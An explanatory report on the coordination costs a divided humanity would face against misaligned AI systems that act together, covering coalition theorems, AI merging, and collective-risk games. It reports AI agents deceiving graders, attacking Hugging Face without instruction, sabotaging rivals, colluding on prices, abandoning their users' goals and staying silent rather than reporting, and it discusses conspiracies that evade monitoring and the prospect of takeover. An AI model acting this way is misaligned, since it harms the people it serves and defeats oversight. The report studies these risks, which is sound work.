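# Coordination costs of a divided humanity facing unified misaligned AI agents

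## What is the worry about a divided humanity facing united AI systems?

Most AI safety research concerns how to build AI systems that do what people want. A smaller body of work, which began on research forums in the late 2010s, considers what would happen if that effort only partly succeeded. In this scenario, many people, firms and states have AI systems that serve them faithfully, while other AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them. All of them compete for money, computing power and political influence. Humans start with nearly all of these resources, but they also compete with one another, and the AI systems with their own aims might not compete among themselves.

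The worry is that this difference in unity would let a small AI side gain on a much larger human one. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern from a national security perspective. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research institute RAND, they argue that humans can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if a global security architecture first keeps competing actors reasonably stable.

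### Principals, alignment and influence

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that does the work the agent. Here, a principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. Principals and agents often want different things. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a group project with a shared grade. The professor cannot see who did what, so a student may rationally slack off. AI systems can depart from their users' wishes for other reasons. For example, people struggle to state their goals fully, and an AI system inherits goals from several sources, some of them contradictory.

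In a narrow sense of the word, an aligned AI tries to do what its own principal wants. If two firms bidding for the same contract each have a perfectly aligned AI, the two systems will work against each other. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about single systems, which can perform almost perfectly while serving one group of principals at the expense of others.

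A misaligned AI pursues aims that no human principal gave it or would endorse. Small cases already exist. *Teaming Up with AI* mentions systems that have used blackmail to override a human, or hidden their abilities to avoid serving a user's goal. The scenario here goes further, since it requires systems that hold resources and use them over years.

Humans and AI systems compete for flexible influence, meaning money, compute, power or other resources whose holder can decide later how to use them. Money is useful to almost anyone, unlike a warehouse full of paperclips, which is useful only to someone who wants paperclips. Humans need flexible influence because they have not yet worked out what they want in the long run.

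### Taylor's symmetry argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano opens his essay "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" (2019) with a case in which misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He borrows an argument from another researcher, Jessica Taylor, for thinking the humans can keep their share. Suppose they split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, the hundred players are interchangeable, so each should expect a hundredth of the final total, which leaves humans together with 99%. This report calls that outcome parity, meaning that humanity's final share of influence roughly matches its starting share of resources.

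Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives the mathematics behind this. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. Shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs and the other players' payoffs stay the same. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly and share the results. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected prize if it knows its opponents' policy.

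In the proof, the majority splits into k − 1 blocks, each the size of the opposing coalition, and each block independently runs the opponents' policy. By symmetry, all k blocks, including the opponents, have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's figures.

Because the blocks act independently, they don't need to trust each other or even talk. In connection with spying, Taylor points out that the majority doesn't have to share any secret more widely than its opponents share theirs. This matters because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would be a problem if the majority needed one big secret plan.

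However, each block must be as united internally as the opposing coalition, and the required block size grows with that coalition. Against an AI coalition holding 1% of everything, humans need blocks of 1%, and a large state already controls more than that. Against a coalition holding a quarter, they need three blocks of a quarter each. Once the AI coalition holds half, all of humanity must form a single block. So the theorem is most reassuring while the AI coalition is still small.

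Parity is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorem is about expected shares. If the contest is winner-takes-all, an expected 99% can mean a 1% chance that humans lose everything and a 99% chance that one human group takes everything. A united majority can also do better than parity in some contests. In Taylor's other theorem, players pick one of k actions, and those who chose the most popular one split the prize. A united majority can agree on an action at random, which leaves an outsider a 1/k chance of guessing it. The majority then gets nearly everything, an advantage it gives up if it is divided.

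### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano needs a premise to apply this argument to the real world, which is not a symmetric game with a fixed prize. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy a misaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, and the humans don't have to spy on the misaligned AI or copy it. Their own AI only has to be as good at finding plans. The assumption is reasonably plausible for ordinary resource gathering, since an aligned AI can make the same investments and the proceeds go to the humans.

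Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be that nobody learns to align capable AI, a problem this scenario assumes is solved. Several of the others would trouble even a perfectly united humanity. Humans are physically fragile and open to persuasion. They also care about the present. If the AI devotes all its resources to shaping the future and humans devote a tenth of theirs, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI's share grow from 1% to 10%.

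The ninth failure, "short-term unity and coordination", is the one about division. Some actors, especially AI systems, it seems, may have long-term values that are easy to state, formalize and reason about. Such actors could explicitly compromise between their values. Humans who want flexible influence do not yet know what they will want, so they cannot do this and must instead agree on how to govern whatever they produce together. The misaligned systems might then form one very efficient coalition with their 1%, while humans fail to form 99 others that match it.

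Christiano credits the point to the cryptographer Wei Dai. In *Strategic Implications of AIs' Ability to Coordinate at Low Cost*, Wei Dai argues that AI systems will probably cooperate far more easily than people do, perhaps by merging their values. Wei Dai warns that the features that keep an AI under its principal's control, such as letting a human shut it down or change it, may also stop it from joining up with other AI systems.

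Christiano does not expect the ninth failure to be a big problem. Its size is limited by how much more efficient a large coalition is, and by how well people who want flexible influence can govern a joint undertaking. He thinks decent solutions to the governance problem exist. He also expects groups with differing preferences to move toward efficient arrangements over time, since otherwise there would be some change that everybody preferred. He concedes that bargaining can break down. This is a large concession, because expecting groups to find deals that suit everyone comes close to assuming that coordination is easy, which is what is in doubt.

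Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to work with. Some readers considered the same eleven items and concluded that it is mostly false. Christiano also replies that humans don't need to match the AI, because a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad. This is true if the majority acts. Ninety-nine groups can each keep up with the AI coalition without communicating, but to stop it, either one group must be strong enough and willing to act alone, or several must agree on who does what. The reply makes the humans' position stronger if they can cooperate, but it depends more on their cooperation than matching the AI does.

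### When division does no harm

Division does humans no harm as long as each group can grow and protect its own share. If all hundred holdings grow at the same rate, the human share stays at 99%, however much the groups dislike each other.

If humans start with 99% of all resources, they can absorb a single loss, even a bad one, but a lasting gap in growth is much more dangerous. Suppose quarrelling destroys a tenth of human resources, once. The human share falls only to about 98.9%. But if division slows humans down so that their resources grow by 5% a year while the AI coalition's grow by 10%, the AI share rises from 1% to about 4% after thirty years and to half after about a century.

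Aligned AI may not be able to protect people from a hostile AI. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum analysis of this question, notes that a defender must secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to find only one. Aligned AI also answers to people who have to obey the law, while a misaligned system can break into servers or hire helpers with stolen money. Defenders have advantages too, including legal access to funds and staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. The analysis rates the balance as uncertain, based on estimates it calls speculative, and concludes that a world of many AI systems may face an existential threat even if alignment is solved.

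Borders make defence harder. A defensive AI acting as police could operate only within its own state's territory, and one acting as an army abroad might start a war. If a takeover can begin wherever defences are weakest, a group that has guarded its own holdings perfectly may still lose them because of a neighbour's carelessness, so the groups cannot protect their shares separately.

### Five conditions under which division is costly

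Taylor's game rules out most of what could go wrong between the human groups. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's essay, points out that the argument needs a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always another's loss, and that the world is not like that. There are five conditions under which division would do real damage:

- Defence is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each group is tempted to leave the cost to the others.
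- Size brings increasing returns, so that one coalition gets more out of its resources than many small groups get out of the same total.
- Humans waste resources on fighting and outbidding each other, while the AI side keeps its own.
- The AI side can buy off human groups singly, with offers that suit each group that accepts and weaken the rest.
- Joint decisions are slow, and the AI side has acted before the humans agree on an answer.

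The third condition needs a word more, because it is easy to file under a different problem. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates contests that leave every participant worse off, such as arms races, from true failures of strategy-stealing, where good values lose out even without any such waste. Carlsmith thinks the wasteful contests are the easier problem, since everybody involved would like them to end. With an outsider present, that is no longer so. If human states burn a third of their wealth on weapons aimed at each other, the AI coalition's share rises from 1% to about 1.5% without its doing anything, and it has every reason to want the race to go on. (The weapons might of course also be of some use against the AI.)

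These losses are the humans' coordination cost, meaning the time, resources and potential gains a group loses because its members must reach, monitor and enforce agreements. In *AGI Will Drastically Increase Economies of Scale* (2019), Wei Dai lists examples from firms and markets, including audits, costly signals of good faith, and trades that never happen because one party knows more than the other. Wei Dai holds that such costs rise faster than the number of people involved, and that most of them come from differences in what people want. Copies of one AI that all serve the same person would avoid nearly all of these costs. Aligned AI could therefore make each principal's organisation very cohesive without reducing the costs between principals. The AI coalition may have coordination costs too, and the difference between the two sides' costs moves the outcome away from parity.

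Researchers can already measure on a small scale how much a group loses by being divided. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had groups of four to sixteen users share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and serving every user reached 64% of the best possible result. When each user had a separate agent, the agents reached 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

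Paliskara and colleagues tried a simple remedy, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the single shared agent, though the largest teams did not. This is only somewhat encouraging, because the users' requests clashed only mildly and no hostile party was trying to exploit the confusion. The experimenters could also appoint a lead and tell it what counted as valuable, whereas rival states would have to agree on both.

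## Would misaligned AI systems act as one side?

Misaligned AI systems don't necessarily share any goals with each other. A system that maximizes the number of paperclips and one that maximizes the number of solved equations are both misaligned, and each would benefit from taking the other's computers. But Christiano's example treats the AI side as a single coalition, which needs some justification.

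### Copies and shared training

The simplest reason to expect unity is that companies run many copies of the same model. If training gives a model an unwanted aim, every copy has it. Different models may also be misaligned in similar ways, since developers train them on much the same text, with similar methods and for similar tasks.

How far copies of a misaligned system would act as one side depends on what kind of goal they have. Two copies that aim to fill the world with paperclips share a goal, because it is met equally well whichever of them makes the paperclips. Two copies that each aim for a high score on their own task have the same goal only in the sense that two applicants for one job do, since each is after its own success. Similar training is even weaker evidence that systems would act as one side, since humans share nearly all their genes and much of their upbringing and still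 fight wars.

Copies can also predict each other. A copy deciding whether to keep a bargain can reason that the other, facing the same choice with the same mind, will decide the same way. Some decision theorists consider this a reason to cooperate even when cheating would go unpunished. So far, though, similarity hasn't reliably led to cooperation. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do badly if all cheat. They settled on the same strategy, then all cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

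### Merging by weighted sum

AIs with different aims would need some way to combine those aims. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compares cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. If the companies merge, they avoid some of the coordination costs of trading, such as haggling and enforcing contracts, but have more trouble getting managers and staff to do what the owners want. AIs might avoid both problems by building a third AI and giving it all their information and assets.

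The third AI would maximise a weighted average of the first two AIs' utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent likes that outcome. For two systems A and B, the successor's function would be

U = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that they agree on beforehand. Suppose A wants computers built and B wants equations solved. With made-up scores out of 100, their choice could look like this:

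| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Successor's score if w = 0.5 | Successor's score if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B keep fighting | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A gets everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| B gets everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Joint project | 70 | 60 | 65 | 68 |

With equal weights, the successor picks the joint project, and both A and B get at least twice what fighting would give them. With a weight of 0.8 for A, the successor gives A everything. The joint project stops being the successor's best choice once A's weight exceeds two-thirds, so B should refuse any weight above that. The two systems still have to bargain, but only once and over a single number. They also have to agree on a scale, because B could double its influence on the successor by doubling all its scores, even though its preferences hadn't changed.

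Dai thinks the main advantage is that A and B need to check the successor only while building it, which seems much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one agent was left. Minds that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party checking the work. That process could stall once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

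The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that merged AIs would have no use for such laws, because they would have no disputes among themselves.

Current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can extract utility functions from them to average, so merging may be no easier for them than it is for people. They might still negotiate a compromise and build a successor to carry it out, but they would then have to give the successor exactly the aims they agreed on, which is the alignment problem again. If people have solved that problem for their own systems, misaligned AIs could presumably use the solution too. Two rival states could also use it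 to build a jointly owned AI, although an AI that one human principal can still change at will would be a poor candidate for merging.

### Alliances of convenience

AIs might also fight on the same side without merging. Humans hold nearly everything of value and can switch AI systems off, so a misaligned AI, whatever its goals, would probably get more of what it wants once human control ends.

Suppose two misaligned AIs each hold 0.5% of all resources and humans hold the other 99%. If one AI seizes everything the other has, it doubles its holdings. If the two instead take the human share and split it equally, each ends up with a hundred times what it started with, and they can still contest the division afterwards.

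European colonial powers behaved somewhat like this. They hated and fought each other, sometimes in the middle of a conquest, and still took over most of the places they went to. They also understood each other much better than they understood the people they were conquering, which made it easier to negotiate. AIs may have a similar advantage, since they could exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one. If humans offered one AI a deal, the others could make it a better offer before the humans heard back.

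### The case against an alliance

Misaligned AIs that allied against humans would still be rivals for everything they won. The weaker partner would have the most to fear from victory and might be safer under human law, because human power is one of the few things that restrain the stronger partner.

Misaligned AI systems would also struggle to check each other's intentions. A modern AI system consists of billions of numbers, and even with a copy of them, its intentions are hard to read. One AI could run a copy of another in simulated situations to see what it did, but a capable system might notice the test and behave well until it ended, a problem human testers already have.

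The need for secrecy favours humans, at least in theory, because a conspiracy has to include every AI system that could expose it, and one informer is enough to reveal it. Humans also decide which AIs monitor which others, and they can mix models from different developers, limit what each one knows, and perhaps reward those that report a plot. Suppose twenty AIs know of a plot and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only about 12%, but if they are copies that always make the same decision, it is 90%.

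Playing AIs off against each other works much better if they are really different, and it works only if some of them are willing to inform on the others. Humans must also be able to tell true accusations from false ones, which gets harder as the AIs become more capable than the people judging those accusations.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant each to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July these agents had sent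 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the automatic grader worked, so that they could pass anyway.

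The board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, the first agent gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine whose assignments traced back to the organiser.

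The agents also developed rules as they went. They set up personal mailboxes, named owners for shared work, and posted HOLD or VETO when they wanted others to stop. During the attack they specialised, and a few coordinators assigned tasks to the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments could give everyone useful information but would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one of them reasoned. An agent that had invented one type of experiment cancelled its own run at the last minute because it judged the risk to its task too high.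 Even so, agents shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding.

Cooperation broke down fairly often. Agents ignored holds, and one found that somebody had overwritten shared work it had asked the others to leave alone. Another gave the board about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this, though one agent apparently trusted a signature without checking it. Much of the joint effort was also pointless, because the agents were trying to fool a grader that they thought would read the records of their work, and OpenAI wasn't using such a grader.

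The incident is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on informers. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But agents with concerns raised them only on the board, if at all. Humans hadn't offered the agents a reward for reporting or an obvious way to do it, so a system designed to encourage informers might do better.

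OpenAI received its first alert on 27 June, when agents in an earlier run were already using a message board. On-call staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A second alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations until 7 July. Many of the agents on the new board, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents carried on inside OpenAI's own systems until a third alert on 19 July led the company to start containing them the next day.

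This is strong evidence that AI agents can organise quickly and on a large scale without human direction, but weaker evidence that they would form a lasting political bloc. About 95% of the agents ran the same internal model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. They also shared only a narrow goal, passing a test. One agent's passing took nothing from the others, so they never had to divide any gains, and the goal would have lapsed when the test ended. A lasting bloc would need a shared long-term aim that held it together for years, through disputes about who gets what.

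The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how coordinated the agents were.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

Experiments can give agents conflicting goals, unlike those of the ExploitGym agents. Anthropic put three copies of the same model to work on one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The copies had four hours in each episode, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

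With every model tested, agents whose instructions gave them incompatible goals ended up in a turf war, even though they were running the same model. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out and disguised their own programs.

The models differed in how the fighting ended. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, though the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the software ran best, and the losers then abandoned what their users had asked for. This type of peace is more worrying for humans, because the agents settled the conflict among themselves at the expense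 of the people they were working for.

Rivals can also unite against a third party. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with the same wholesale cost and an instruction to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price falls almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other to the penny. This comes closest to an alliance of convenience against humans, but collusion was easy here because the agents could all see the agreed price and notice immediately if one of them undercut it. A partner in a conspiracy may be able to cheat in secret.

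Similarity between agents also caused problems. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a software project the same name. In another, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Copies that try to do the same thing at the same time can interfere with each other, and they may all make the same mistake.

AI agents can also be bad at pooling what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts among them, so that the evidence they had in common pointed to the wrong one. To choose correctly, agents had to share what only they knew and take account of what the others shared. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly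 every time, so for most models, dividing the same information among four copies led to much worse choices. This is a coordination cost on the AI side.

### Who belongs to the coalition

A small group of AIs could do a lot of damage if its members held the right positions. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. They counted a coalition as colluding if its choices lowered the team's result by at least a set amount. They also measured the coalition's advantage, which is how much closer its members came to their own best possible results than non-members did.

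In the hospital setting, one agent controlled the supply of shared resources. The researchers told some coalitions to pursue their own reward while keeping the team's total result unchanged, so that nobody would notice. Members of coalitions that included the supplier fell short of their best results by only 0.02 to 0.08, on average. Coalitions made up only of departments from one hospital fell short by 0.2 to 0.32, because they had few useful actions available. When coalitions tried to harm the whole team, even if they harmed themselves too, those with the supplier also tended to do more damage.

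Agents may also collude without being told to, but the evidence for this is thin. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents with ordinary instructions a secret channel, and in 11 of 19 models the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the team. Even if the channel had no effect, about half of the models would show an advantage by chance. The number rose to 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose harmless actions. In other tests, colluders hurt themselves because they all went for the same task.

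*COLOSSEUM* cannot show whether AIs would choose to ally, because the researchers picked the members of each coalition and usually gave every agent in a team the same model. But it suggests that humans should worry at least as much about which AIs conspire as about how many do.

### How much unity to expect

The evidence suggests that misaligned AI systems would be cohesive within a model family and much less so beyond it. Copies of one model with compatible short-term goals can organise within hours, divide up the work and make some sacrifices for each other, though with a fair amount of confusion. When the same copies are given incompatible goals, they fight, although the most capable model in Anthropic's experiment nearly always made peace within four hours. Nobody has yet observed AIs with different long-term aims forming a lasting alliance or merging.

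Whether misaligned AIs act as one side matters for Taylor's theorem, in which each human group has to match the size of the opposing coalition. Suppose misaligned AIs control 12% of all resources. If they act as one, humans need united blocks of 12%. If they split into four equal and independent factions, perhaps one for each developer whose models are misaligned, humans need blocks of only about 3%.

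Counting on such a split would be risky. Developers have commercial reasons to train AIs that work well in teams, and OpenAI found that agents trained to cooperate through an official tool had also learned to cooperate through improvised channels. The factions also might not need to trust each other much. In the pricing experiment, customers paid more even though the sellers remained rivals pursuing their own profits.

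## Why might people fail to defend an interest they all share?

Nearly every person, firm and state would lose if misaligned AI took control, but many may still do nothing to prevent it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they all know what to do and have the means to do it.

A successful defence is a public good, so it also protects groups that didn't pay for it. These groups can free ride, enjoying the benefit while others pay. Suppose every dollar of defence spending prevents ten dollars of losses, spread evenly over the 99 human groups in Christiano's example. Humanity as a whole should spend the money. But a group that spends a dollar saves itself only about ten cents, so it does better to keep the dollar, whatever the others do.

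Olson expected the problem to be worst in groups with many members who each have a small stake. A state facing a third of all losses would save itself more than three dollars for every dollar it spent, so it would pay for some defence even if nobody else did. Smaller members could then leave defence to that state, which Olson called "the exploitation of the great by the small". Where no member has such a large stake, he thought people usually contribute only if they are compelled to or receive a reward reserved for contributors.

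In Taylor's theorem, splitting humanity into 99 equal blocks does no harm as long as each block only has to keep pace with the AI coalition, but 99 equal blocks are badly placed to provide anything they share. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, so rational actors may skimp on costly safety measures if they believe that others will provide them.

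### Three games

Whether a party facing a common threat gains by free riding depends on how everyone's contributions combine. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to spend 3 units on defence. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first.

If every contribution gives both states 2 units of protection, they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
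| A holds back | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by holding back whether or not B contributes, and the same is true of B. So both hold back and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had contributed. A would gain by holding back even if it were certain that B would contribute, so trust doesn't solve this.

Now suppose defence is worth 4 to each state if both contribute, and nothing otherwise. The cost is the same and so is the result of contributing together, but the game is now a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will:

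| | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Neither state gains by withholding its contribution if the other contributes. But a state that contributes alone wastes its 3 units, so with these numbers A should contribute only if it is more than 75% sure that B will too. Suspicion can therefore lead to the same bad outcome as selfishness, though in a stag hunt reassurance can prevent it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws this distinction for agreements to restrain AI development. If no actor gains by being the only one to break the agreement, the problem is one of assurance, and universal compliance can be stable.

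In a threshold game, defence works only if enough players contribute. Suppose there are five states, three contributions are enough, and success is worth 4 to each of the five. One state's payoff then depends on how many of the others contribute:

| Other states contributing | It contributes | It holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 4 |

A state should contribute only if exactly two others do. Two types of outcome are stable. Either nobody contributes, or three states contribute and two free-ride. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* points out that the best result for the group is any mix of contributions that exactly meets the target, even an unfair one. Every state would like to be one of the two that contribute nothing, so they may haggle over who contributes.

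### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways separate efforts can combine to produce a public good. Under total effort, the result is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it is only as good as the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is as good as the largest. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, retold in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, was an island ringed by dikes, where one low dike is enough to flood everyone.

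Defence against misaligned AI depends partly on containment, which is a weakest-link problem because the least careful laboratory limits everyone's safety. Suppose twenty laboratories each hold a dangerous system, and each has an independent 99% chance of containing it. The chance that nothing escapes is about 82%. If carelessness lowers one laboratory's chance to 80%, the overall chance drops to 66%, and the other nineteen cannot raise it above 80% however careful they are.

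Inventing a countermeasure, such as a reliable test for misalignment, is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's success is enough if it shares the result. Finding flaws in widely used software is closer to a total-effort problem, because each flaw somebody reports leaves one fewer for the AI side to exploit. A single defence can also involve more than one rule, as when one firm can write a repair for everybody but every operator has to install it.

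When a shared defence is only as strong as its weakest link, a group that skimps on its part lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it has little to gain from free riding. Everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work if only the best single effort counts, which is called the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the least free riding for weakest links and the most for best shots, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. They offered this as one explanation of why people free ride much less than the traditional theory predicts.

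This is good news for containment only if every laboratory can afford good security and believes in the danger. A firm close to bankruptcy may do little to secure its systems. The others would gain nothing by raising their own security beyond that firm's level, but they could pay to improve the firm's security. That payment is a public good too, and each would prefer that another made it.

The actor with the most at stake may well develop countermeasures alone, as Olson's large member would. It might then keep them to itself as an advantage over human rivals.

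### The collective-risk experiment

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that modeled a shared danger as a threshold game. Students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw what the others had put in. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

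A fair share was €20, or €2 per round, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, a player could expect to keep an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. None of the ten groups at 10% risk reached the target, which was reasonable because players were better off paying nothing. At 50% risk, where paying a fair share and paying nothing were worth the same on average, one group in ten succeeded. At 90% risk, only five in ten did, even though success was worth five times as much to each player as paying nothing.

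*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the same game on five AI models of the sort that companies might deploy in large numbers. In groups of six copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid about as much when there was no risk and the money was wasted. The models seem to have cooperated mostly out of habit, and several kept paying even though they correctly answered, when asked, that keeping the money was worth more.

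The habit of paying exactly €2 a round (the euros were only game units) was useful at high risk but fragile. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, because nearly every copy paid that amount. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and when one copy of it joined five of Gemini, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to pay slightly more than necessary, coped with a Qwen member. A common defence that asks each member for exactly enough can fail because of one member, so it is worth asking for slightly more.

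Within any one group, whoever contributes least ends up with the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tended to copy whichever model earned more. In a population of six, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, groups of the models favored by this process reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of thirty with randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. A handful of great powers, each choosing the AI that puts it ahead of the others, would be more like the population of six.

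### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges of their own contributions.

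When groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one player gave much less than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them avoided it. But when the loss was €15 and the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all ten groups failed. On average they bought 77 chips, about half of what they had pledged.

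The difference comes from what a player risks by holding back one chip. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everyone plans to buy 15. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. If the size of the loss is uncertain, the missing chip still costs the player €15 on average, so the temptation to hold it back is no greater.

If the threshold is instead somewhere between 100 and 200, and everyone plans to buy 20 chips to be safe, leaving out one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player saves €1 and loses an average of 15 cents from the added risk, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid. Across all ten players the chip was worth €2, so the unclear threshold has turned a game of trust into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group does better if everyone buys the chip but each player does better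 by leaving it out.

The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should fail. Full contributions are stable only if

W ≤ X / (c − b)

where W is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, X is the loss to each player, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what a chip pays each player. With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the limit is about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of it:

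| Possible threshold | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
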